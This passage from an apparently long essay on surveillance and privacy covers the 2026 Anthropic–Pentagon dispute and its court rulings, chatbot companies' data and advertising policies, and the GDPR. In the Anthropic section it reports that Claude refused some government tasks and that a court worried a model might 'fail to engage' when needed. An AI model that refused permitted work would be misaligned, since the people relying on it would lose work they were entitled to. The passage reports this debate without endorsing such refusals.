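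An experiment can separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of current events. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of 255 participants that the government monitors online activity, then asked them all how willing they would be to comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. Among people who accepted surveillance as necessary, the reminder made those who thought they held a minority view less willing to speak. The sample was small, and the study measured stated willingness rather than actual comments. But the result suggests that surveillance may mainly discourage people from voicing unpopular opinions, an effect that would be hard to detect in a total count of posts or page views.

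None of these studies tested joined files, purchased data or language models. Purchases from brokers are mostly secret, and people can't be frightened by something they have never heard of. But the government has publicised its use of data to find people for immigration enforcement. Fear of being found may keep people from filing tax returns or visiting clinics, and counting page views would miss both effects.

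## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over domestic surveillance

A government agency that wants a language model to search purchased data or intercepted messages will usually get it from a private company. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and any of them could refuse to let the government use its model to watch the public. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused in February 2026, and the government responded by trying to cut it off from federal business. The dispute tests whether one supplier's refusal can limit what a state does with AI.

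### From a contract to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which Judge Rita Lin issued that August after both sides had submitted evidence. Government users had a separate version, Claude Gov, which had looser rules than the public one and could be used for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the usage policy, which customers accept when they buy access, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person in control.

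Anthropic had no technical way to check that the Pentagon followed this policy. It couldn't see what users typed, and it couldn't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The software recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

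Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

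Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. Agencies with no part in the dispute, including the Treasury, the housing finance regulator and the Department of Veterans Affairs, were already cutting off Claude.

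### What the rivals agreed to

By then the Pentagon had alternatives. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) reported that a senior official had told Axios that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to drop their usual guardrails for Pentagon work. One of the three had accepted "all lawful purposes" for both classified and unclassified systems, and the official said the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. Another official said xAI had already agreed to let its model Grok be used for classified work, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. These officials were negotiating and had a reason to make Anthropic look isolated, but OpenAI did announce a deal within hours of the break.

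OpenAI's terms also mention surveillance. According to an opinion article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal was "rushed", and the company revised the language after a public backlash. The article reports that legal experts still found the language too weak because its standard was "consistent with applicable law". When a limit on surveillance extends only as far as the law does, the government's interpretation of the law determines what is prohibited. Anthropic's policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans whether or not the law allowed it.

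That difference matters because the law leaves much surveillance unrestricted. American agencies maintain that they can buy location data from brokers without a warrant. Under a contract that only requires following the law, an agency that may buy location data for a million phones may also have a model search it for everyone who attended a protest. Under Anthropic's policy, the agency would first have to argue that the search was not mass surveillance. It might still win that argument, because only the agency would know what it had searched for.

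Other suppliers' policies have the same weakness. A company that relies on its customer's word, or on journalists, will enforce its policy only when somebody happens to discover a violation. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from Azure, its cloud service, but only after press reports that the unit was using it for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The *Guardian* later reported that the immigration agency ICE had more than tripled the data it kept on Azure in six months, to nearly 1,400 terabytes. Microsoft replied that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and that it did not believe ICE was engaged in it. The increase in stored data doesn't prove that ICE was.

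Anthropic's supporters sometimes overstate its opposition to surveillance. The Decoder notes that the company has contracts with Palantir, which works directly with ICE. Anthropic's restriction also covered only Americans, so it did not protect foreigners.

### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon's main argument is that voters elect the president and Congress, who answer for what the armed forces do, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", in a post reported in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. This argument applies whatever one thinks of Anthropic's two limits, and people who welcome them might object if another supplier used its contract to stop the military from defending an ally. The Pentagon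 also denied that it wanted to do what Anthropic feared, and an official told Albergotti that the dispute had "nothing to do with surveillance".

The Pentagon also argues that weapons and intelligence systems have to work when needed. In December Michael asked Amodei whether Claude could help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration say that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during such an attack. Anthropic calls this "patently false" and says that every draft it offered allowed missile defence. Whichever account is right, officials did not want to depend on a supplier's judgement in an emergency, and one told Axios that negotiating individual uses was impractical.

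Anthropic told the Pentagon in an email that AI changes what can be done to Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Once a model can read purchased records, the existing legal power to buy them exposes far more people, even though the law has not changed. Allowing "all lawful uses" therefore allows surveillance that legislators had no reason to consider. Anthropic also objected on technical grounds that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

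Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. This answers much of the objection that Anthropic was acting undemocratically, because a company that declines a sale doesn't overrule an elected government. The answer is weaker when the military already relies on the company's product. In February, Claude was one of the few models available for classified work, and the military couldn't replace it immediately.

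The reliability argument is harder for Anthropic to dismiss. Tokson worried that machines used in automated policing, unlike soldiers, do not refuse orders. A model trained to refuse mass surveillance would restore part of that check, even where its maker couldn't see what the user was asking. But a commander can't fully rely on a model that might refuse. The check would also differ from Tokson's South Korean example, where each soldier could decide for himself whether to fire, because a few people at one company would decide in advance for every copy of the model.

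### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Lin blocked the government's measures within weeks, after saying at a hearing that if the Pentagon was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a limited risk of financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military buys AI during a war, and found that the balance favoured the government. The final rulings came four weeks apart.

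| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
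| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The two rulings differ largely because of how the statutes are worded. Congress passed the one in the California case out of concern about attacks on military networks through global supply chains. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Lin did not consider a company openly enforcing contractual limits in good faith to be the "adversary" Congress had in mind. The statute in the Washington case does not contain that word. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks, regardless of the company's reasons. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with the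 California ruling, as reported in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, and wording doesn't explain that disagreement. Lin found that officials had set out to make a public example of Anthropic. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael said that the risk grew as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The same usage limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". The government would probably not have been close to a deal with Anthropic if it truly feared that the company would commit sabotage.

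The D.C. Circuit majority concluded instead that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI policy. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin was also reviewing much harsher measures. Anthropic's refusal may explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it doesn't easily explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should have to cancel its subscription.

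The courts also disagreed about the danger posed by the model itself. The D.C. Circuit worried that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The court noted that Claude had already refused some tasks for government users. Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates.

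Lin had pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Testing should catch a model that always refuses a kind of task, but could miss one that refuses only in rare conditions. The majority's fear therefore has some basis, but it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood out because it had said in advance which uses it would not allow.

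Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority had extended it to an American company that openly built safety limits into its product. She warned that contractors would in future have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a national security threat.

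Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition argues, among other things, that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction. The petition was still pending in late November.

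Neither court ruled on whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Lin also left open whether a company's choice about how customers may use its technology is protected speech, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Matthew Guariglia notes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*. She protected Anthropic's right to criticise the Pentagon in public, so a supplier that declined the same clause without criticising the Pentagon publicly might have a weaker case.

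### One willing seller

A company can successfully defend its refusal in court and still fail to stop the surveillance, because the government needs only one willing supplier. Suppose four companies could supply a suitable model and each is 80 per cent likely to refuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, which leaves the government a 59 per cent chance of finding a supplier. With ten such companies, the chance that all refuse falls to 11 per cent. For four companies to block the purchase nine times out of ten, each would have to be about 97 per cent likely to refuse.

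Real companies influence each other's decisions. When one refuses, the others can win its business, and if the government punishes it, they also learn what could happen to them if they refuse. Suppose the first of four companies is 80 per cent likely to refuse, but its treatment reduces the likelihood to 50 per cent for each of the other three. The chance that all four refuse is then only 10 per cent. But staff who move between companies and share professional norms may also persuade several employers to refuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though in a personal capacity.

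The number of suppliers is also uncertain. An agency can run an open-weight model without asking its maker, so at least one model is nearly always available. But that model may be less capable, and any model needs security approval before it can handle classified material. For a short time, the number of usable suppliers may therefore be close to one, which would give a refusal much more force than a count of all suppliers suggests.

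The dispute partly supports the claim that competition erodes privacy protections. Anthropic kept a protection that its rivals were readier to give up, and it was worse off as a result. But much of its loss came from the government's punishment rather than from competition. In the earlier example of two companies, a fine for abandoning privacy kept both of them protecting it, whereas the Pentagon in effect fined the company that protected it. With a fine of 1.5 for protecting privacy, mutual protection is worth only 1.5 to each company instead of 3, which is less than the 2 that each gets when neither protects it. The companies then no longer share an interest in restraint, so an agreement among suppliers would not solve the problem.

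A law could stop agencies from running certain searches on Americans, however many companies were willing to sell them the software, because it would bind the buyer. Guariglia supports Anthropic's right to refuse, but objects to a system in which military officials and an AI company decide in closed-door negotiations how much surveillance the public is exposed to. Congress, in his view, has left people dependent on "the whims of private companies". A limit set by Congress would also answer the Pentagon's democratic objection, because elected legislators would have chosen it. Congress has so far declined to set one, so for now a company's policy may be the only limit in force.

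### What the refusal changed

Refusing was expensive for Anthropic. The company told the court it estimated that, if the full measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by several billion dollars. Lin's injunction prevented some of the damage, but more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and a partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic survived, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, but a smaller supplier that depended on military contracts might have gone out of business.

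The main harm to the Pentagon was delay. Its chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove Claude, and the military kept using the model in operations against Iran after the talks had collapsed. By 20 November the Pentagon no longer used it for "war activities", Michael said in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be a much broader limit than the ban on autonomous weapons that Anthropic had insisted on keeping. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon abandoned or postponed any surveillance of Americans because it lacked Claude.

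Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's demand a public issue. A clause that officials might otherwise have settled in private became the subject of two lawsuits. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from groups as different as 149 former judges, retired military leaders and Catholic theologians. In a poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 76 per cent of Americans opposed letting the government force AI companies to give it unrestricted access to their technology for surveilling citizens. Because the question mentioned both force and surveillance, the result is weak evidence of whether the same people would want a company to overrule the military on other matters.

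Publicity probably also affected at least one rival's contract. OpenAI revised its terms after the backlash, and critics would have had no stricter policy to compare them with if Anthropic had not refused. How much protection the revision adds depends on how the government interprets the law.

The next supplier to refuse the Pentagon will know what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared being treated the same way without prior findings or process. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a company because it trained limits into its model, whatever the company's reasons. If the full court reverses the ruling, refusing will be safer, but the Pentagon will still be free to buy from another company, as Lin's order acknowledged.

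## What AI companies do with users' conversations

Unlike Anthropic, which couldn't see what the military typed into Claude Gov, the company behind an ordinary chatbot can usually read what its customers type. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. The company can use these conversations to train new models or choose advertisements, and it can keep them for years. Whatever it keeps may later reach a hacker, a court or the police. Chatbots offer a fairer test of the claim that competition erodes privacy than the Pentagon dispute did, because several rich companies are competing for the same users and no government is punishing those that protect privacy.

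### What the privacy policies allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares what six American companies tell their users. By some estimates, the six have nearly 90 per cent of the American chatbot market. The researchers collected 28 documents, including privacy policies, sub-policies and help pages, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They sorted the contents by hand into categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second researcher reviewed each person's work.

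| Company | Trains on consumers' chats by default | How long it keeps them | Training on teenagers' chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently | Some indefinitely | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Yes, since autumn 2025 | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training | Does not accept users under 18 |
| Google | Yes | 18 months unless the user changes it, three years if a reviewer has read them | Only if they opt in |
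| Meta | Yes | No fixed limit | Probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | Deletes them periodically | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Some indefinitely | Probably |

The table gives the general rule for each company, but all six seem to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

The main finding, that all six companies train on chats by default, is well supported for every company except Amazon. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Their finding on children is weaker. They report that four companies appear to train on children's chats, but for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI they inferred this from the companies' silence. They also contradict themselves about Amazon, which accepts users from the age of 13 according to their text but not according to their summary table.

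Companies generally leave business customers' chats out of training unless those customers agree to it, the opposite of the default for consumers. So these companies can run a chatbot without learning from its users, and they do so for customers who negotiate contracts and employ lawyers. Consumers would have to look through several documents to find out whether a company trains on their chats, and King and colleagues needed six for OpenAI alone.

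A company's privacy policy may permit more than the company actually does. But King and colleagues cite a *Business Insider* investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw details that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the material.

### Did rivals cause the changes?

Until the autumn of 2025 Anthropic was the exception among the six, because it trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, announced that it would use chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans for training. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice. The Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms,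 recorded it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allowed training unless the user turned it off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic also extended retention from 30 days to five years for people who allowed training.

Anthropic's main rivals were already training on chats, so the timing fits the claim of a race. It also had an incentive to join them. Developers say they have already collected as much English text from the web as they can, according to King and colleagues, and a company that doesn't train on its users' chats gives up a source of data that its competitors have. Anthropic said the data would make Claude better at coding and reasoning and help detect scams and abuse. It did not mention competitors, but it also needs a better model to compete, so its stated reason doesn't rule out a race. Evidence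 is lacking on whether its earlier restraint had put it at a disadvantage, or whether the six companies would have preferred a rule that stopped them all.

Meta (2025) announced in October that from 16 December it would, in most regions, use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they saw. Someone who chatted about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation for advertising. Reuters' *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025) reported that users could not opt out, although the change applied only to people who used Meta AI.

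For years, Meta had chosen advertisements based on what people posted and liked, and it treated their chats as another sign of their interests. It was not catching up with ChatGPT, the market leader, which carried no advertisements at the time. Meta would have had the same reason to use chats to choose advertisements if it had faced no rival chatbot.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertisements a "last resort" in May 2024 and said he found combining them with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI to Show Ads in ChatGPT for Logged-In U.S. Adults* (2026). The company's privacy policy of June 2025 still ruled out using personal data for targeted advertising, according to Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality*. But OpenAI announced advertisements in January 2026 and began showing them on 9 February to American adults on its free plan and its cheap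 Go plan. It later rewrote the policy to cover them, as Search Engine Land's *OpenAI updates privacy policy as ads expand in ChatGPT* describes. By 21 October, advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

In the American test, OpenAI matched advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements they had previously responded to (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users could turn personalisation off in their settings. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, August 2026) describes stricter later terms, under which OpenAI asks people before it personalises their advertisements. If they decline, it uses only the current topic, their general location and the type of device.

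OpenAI promises that advertisers never see anyone's chats and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. It also keeps advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. But advertisers can describe the conversations they want to reach and add tracking codes to their links, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. If a mortgage broker aimed one advertisement at people worried about their repayments, the broker could therefore guess what anyone who clicked on it had been discussing.

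Altman said OpenAI made the change because many people want to use a lot of AI without paying for it. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* also links the advertising to the cost of AI, and Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) links it to a possible sale of shares to the public. OpenAI's announcement came a month after Meta's change took effect, so Meta's example may have given it some encouragement, but OpenAI's own costs are enough to explain the decision. Competition probably contributed less directly, because a company whose rivals offer free chatbots can't easily charge everybody and has to find the money elsewhere.

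Not all of OpenAI's rivals have followed it into advertising. Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy still involved no advertising or sale of data, according to Clubic's *Anthropic change les règles pour Claude*. The Keyword's *OpenAI COO says ChatGPT ads will be an iterative process* reports that the AI search company Perplexity phased out its advertising tests over concerns about trust.

The same Anthropic policy does reduce privacy in another way, by now allowing the company to ask consumers to prove their age or identity, in some cases with an official document and a face scan. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggests that one cause was the American government, which had just barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models when the company had no immediate way to check who its users were. If so, competitors did not cause this loss of privacy.

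Of these changes, only Anthropic's decision to train on chats looks much like a response to competition. A company's existing business, its costs or a government's demands can explain the others.

OpenAI's advertisements have not provoked much backlash from users. OpenAI reported in March that they had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, though it did not publish those measures. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 800 million in October 2025 to more than 1.2 billion a year later, so new users more than replaced any who left because of the advertisements. The advertising business reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

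### Why personal data is cheap

People may be giving up their conversations because they care little about privacy, or because other people's disclosures have already revealed much about them. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) develops the second explanation in a mathematical model of a platform that buys personal data. People resemble their friends, colleagues and neighbours, so one person's disclosure helps the platform infer things about others who disclosed nothing. This effect is called a data externality. Someone whom others have already exposed has less privacy left to protect, and will sell their own data for less.

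Suppose Ana and Ben each value their privacy from a company at 10, and full knowledge of either person is worth 6 to the company. If Ana's data revealed nothing about Ben, the company would buy from neither, because it would have to pay 10 for something worth 6. That would be the right result, since their privacy is worth more to them than their data is to the company.

Now suppose that Ana's data reveals 70 per cent of what there is to know about Ben. The company pays Ana 10. It gains 6 from knowing her and 4.2 (70 per cent of 6) from what it learns about Ben, for a profit of 0.2. Ana breaks even. Ben, whom nobody asked, loses 7 and gets nothing. Although the buyer and the seller both agreed to the sale, it leaves the three parties 6.8 worse off in total.

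Ben would now sell his own data for 3, because he has only 30 per cent of his privacy left to lose. The company wouldn't pay that, since the information it still lacks is worth only 1.8 to it. It does much better if it approaches Ana and Ben at the same time. If each expects the other to sell, each expects to lose privacy worth 7 whether or not they sell, and will accept 3 for the rest. The company then pays 6 in total for information worth 12.

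| | Company | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana sells for 10 | +0.2 | 0 | −7 | −6.8 |
| Both sell for 3 | +6 | −7 | −7 | −8 |

Ana and Ben each value their privacy at 10 but sell their data for 3, so a low price for data is poor evidence that people don't value their privacy.

This outcome depends on the numbers in the example. If Ana's data revealed less than two-thirds of Ben, the company would lose money by paying her 10. If Ana and Ben each valued their privacy at only 4, the company would gain more from full knowledge of both than they would lose, so stopping the trade would be wasteful, even though Ben might still go unpaid.

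Chatbot users receive a service instead of cash, but the same reasoning applies. A conversation can also expose other people more directly than the model requires. Someone who asks how to deal with a difficult manager or a sick parent describes a person who never consented. Naidu (2025) reports in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Instagram's revised policy covers information that others give Meta's AI about a user. How much one person's chats reveal about another is uncertain, and in practice it may be far below 70 per cent for most pairs of people.

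Acemoglu and colleagues also found that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. A second company can offer Ana a better deal, but neither company has any reason to compensate Ben. The company in the last row of the table is 6 better off, so it is not trapped in a race to the bottom.

### Competition for more privacy

Companies also compete by offering more privacy. In April 2021, for example, Apple started requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Previously, apps could do this unless the phone's owner found a setting to limit it. Industry estimates of the share of people who agree have ranged from about a quarter to about half. In February 2022, Meta told investors that the change would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion.

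Users seem to have benefited too. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, Bian, Pagel and colleagues compared American postal areas and found that a 10 per cent larger share of iPhone users was associated with a fall of roughly 3 per cent in complaints of financial fraud. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not observe whose data had reached the fraudsters, but it suggests that less tracking gave criminals less data to use.

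Apple's prompt did not end tracking. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) examined 1,759 apps before and after the change and found about as many tracking tools in them. The change made it harder to follow individuals, but some apps still did so by combining details of a device into a "fingerprint". Apple's rules also did not restrict what a company does with data from its own services, which favours large companies, including Apple. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million for the way it had applied the prompt.

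Apple makes most of its money from devices and services, so it could afford a change that hurt advertisers. It also controls the iPhone, so an app company that ignored the prompt risked losing access to the App Store. The rule therefore bound competitors much as a law would. Few companies can impose such a rule, and those that can may favour themselves.

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, finished introducing end-to-end encryption in 2016, so that only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt its messages. A chatbot undermines this protection because the company's computers have to process the unencrypted message to answer it.

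Private cloud processing is meant to close that gap. The company runs the model in a sealed part of a server that its own staff are not supposed to be able to inspect. Before sending a message, the user's phone checks that the server is running approved software and then encrypts the message so that only this software can open it. The server deletes the message after replying. Apple announced such a system in 2024, and Meta announced one for WhatsApp in 2025.

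In May 2026 Meta began introducing an "Incognito Chat" built on it. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that people don't always feel they should have to share such information with AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Meta launches WhatsApp ‘incognito’ mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (2026). Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) pointed out that rival companies could still see the questions and answers in their own incognito modes. The criticism was self-serving, but the difference is real. The privacy of a rival's temporary chat depends on the company keeping its promise, whereas Meta claims to have built Incognito Chat so that it can't read the conversations.

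Outsiders can't easily confirm that claim. Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* (2026) notes that Meta has published a technical paper on the design, which lets specialists look for flaws. Android Authority's *Meta says its new Incognito AI chats are 'completely private'* notes that the announcement did not explicitly rule out training on the chats, though Meta would have nothing to train on if it truly neither sees nor stores them. The hardware is a more serious worry, because researchers have extracted secrets from sealed processors of this kind by tampering with the machines, and Meta controls access to the machines that run these chats.

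Even so, a company can't hand over data it can't read. The police found Okello Chatrie because Google held his location history. Google has since moved that history onto users' phones and can no longer answer such warrants in the same way. Private processing could do the same for conversations, so a commercial decision about a chatbot could also limit what a government can obtain.

### When each direction wins

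Within a year, Meta has started using chats with its AI to choose advertisements on Instagram and has promised WhatsApp users a chat that even Meta can't read. The policies probably differ because the products make money in different ways. An advertising business earns more when it knows more about people. Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in 2026, is supposed to earn a small fee from transactions, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month for heavy users.

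Muse is also of little use to people who don't trust it. An assistant that manages somebody's finances has to see their accounts, whereas a chatbot that suggests recipes needs to know little about its user. In *Meta's new motto*, Fried (2026) calls the shift an acknowledgement that the company that wins the assistant market will have to reassure people about their emails, money and health. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised a fully private mode for such assistants. As of late September, Meta was still preparing the option that would prevent it from accessing Muse users' data, and by default it could train on their interactions.

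Customers also have to be able to tell when a company is protecting their privacy. Plaintiffs in a proposed class action accuse Perplexity of passing chats from its Incognito Mode to other companies, including Meta, for advertising. The claim is unproven, but users had no way to check it. When buyers can't tell a private product from one that only claims to be private, an honest company bears the cost of protection but gets no more credit than a dishonest one. Business customers are better placed because they can write privacy protections into a contract and sue if the company breaks it.

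In the earlier example of two companies, protecting privacy was profitable only if customers would pay a premium worth more than 1, the gain from collecting data. Some customers clearly do pay for privacy. Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025) warned people about Meta's change, and Proton sells encrypted email and offers its own chatbot. But ChatGPT's growth suggests that most people would pay only a small premium, at least when losing privacy means seeing an advertisement next to an answer. The premium may be larger for a visible harm, such as a leak of intimate conversations.

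Even well-informed customers who can afford privacy can buy it only for their own chats. If Ben pays for a private chatbot and Ana uses a free one that learns from her, he still loses 7. Because much of the benefit of privacy goes to people other than the customer, the market will tend to supply too little of it, even when companies compete honestly to provide it.

King and colleagues recommend that companies train only on the chats of people who have opted in. That would have changed the default for hundreds of millions of users, and many would probably decline, judging by Apple's prompt. European law already restricts training on personal data, but the United States has no general federal privacy law, and King and colleagues want Congress to pass one. Even under an opt-in rule, Ana could opt in and expose Ben. King and colleagues also propose filtering personal information out of chats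 before training, which would protect Ben better if the filter removed details about everyone mentioned and not only about the user. Of the six companies, only Microsoft stated explicitly that it removed identifying details from chats before training on them. Such a filter would still be imperfect, because people in the deanonymisation experiments often remained recognisable after software had masked their names.

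## The European Union's revision of its data protection rules

The European Union already has the kind of general privacy law that King and colleagues want Congress to pass. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking it. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward amendments that would loosen the GDPR, partly to help European companies compete, which is the kind of change the race claim predicts.

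### What European law requires

The GDPR covers personal data, which is information about anyone who could be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on cost and technology, so the law covers more data as deanonymisation improves, even if it is not amended. For example, a forum post that was safely anonymous when an investigator needed days to find its author may count as personal data once a language model can find the author for a few dollars.

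A company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. An AI developer can't ask everyone who has posted on a public forum for consent, so it usually relies on "legitimate interest". According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, the company must then show that it has a defined and lawful interest, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that interest. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records and political opinions.

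The company must also state its purpose when it collects data, and it can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. This rule is the closest European law comes to banning function creep. For example, a shop that collects addresses to deliver furniture can't simply pass them to a credit-scoring company.

The GDPR does not cover criminal investigations, which have their own directive, or national security. The AI Act of 2024 restricts some police surveillance. Since February 2025 it has banned anyone from scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage to build a facial recognition database. It also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or independent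 authority has to approve each use, in advance unless the case is urgent. Searching recorded footage for a face remains legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk and requires measures such as record-keeping and human oversight.

### Two packages with similar names

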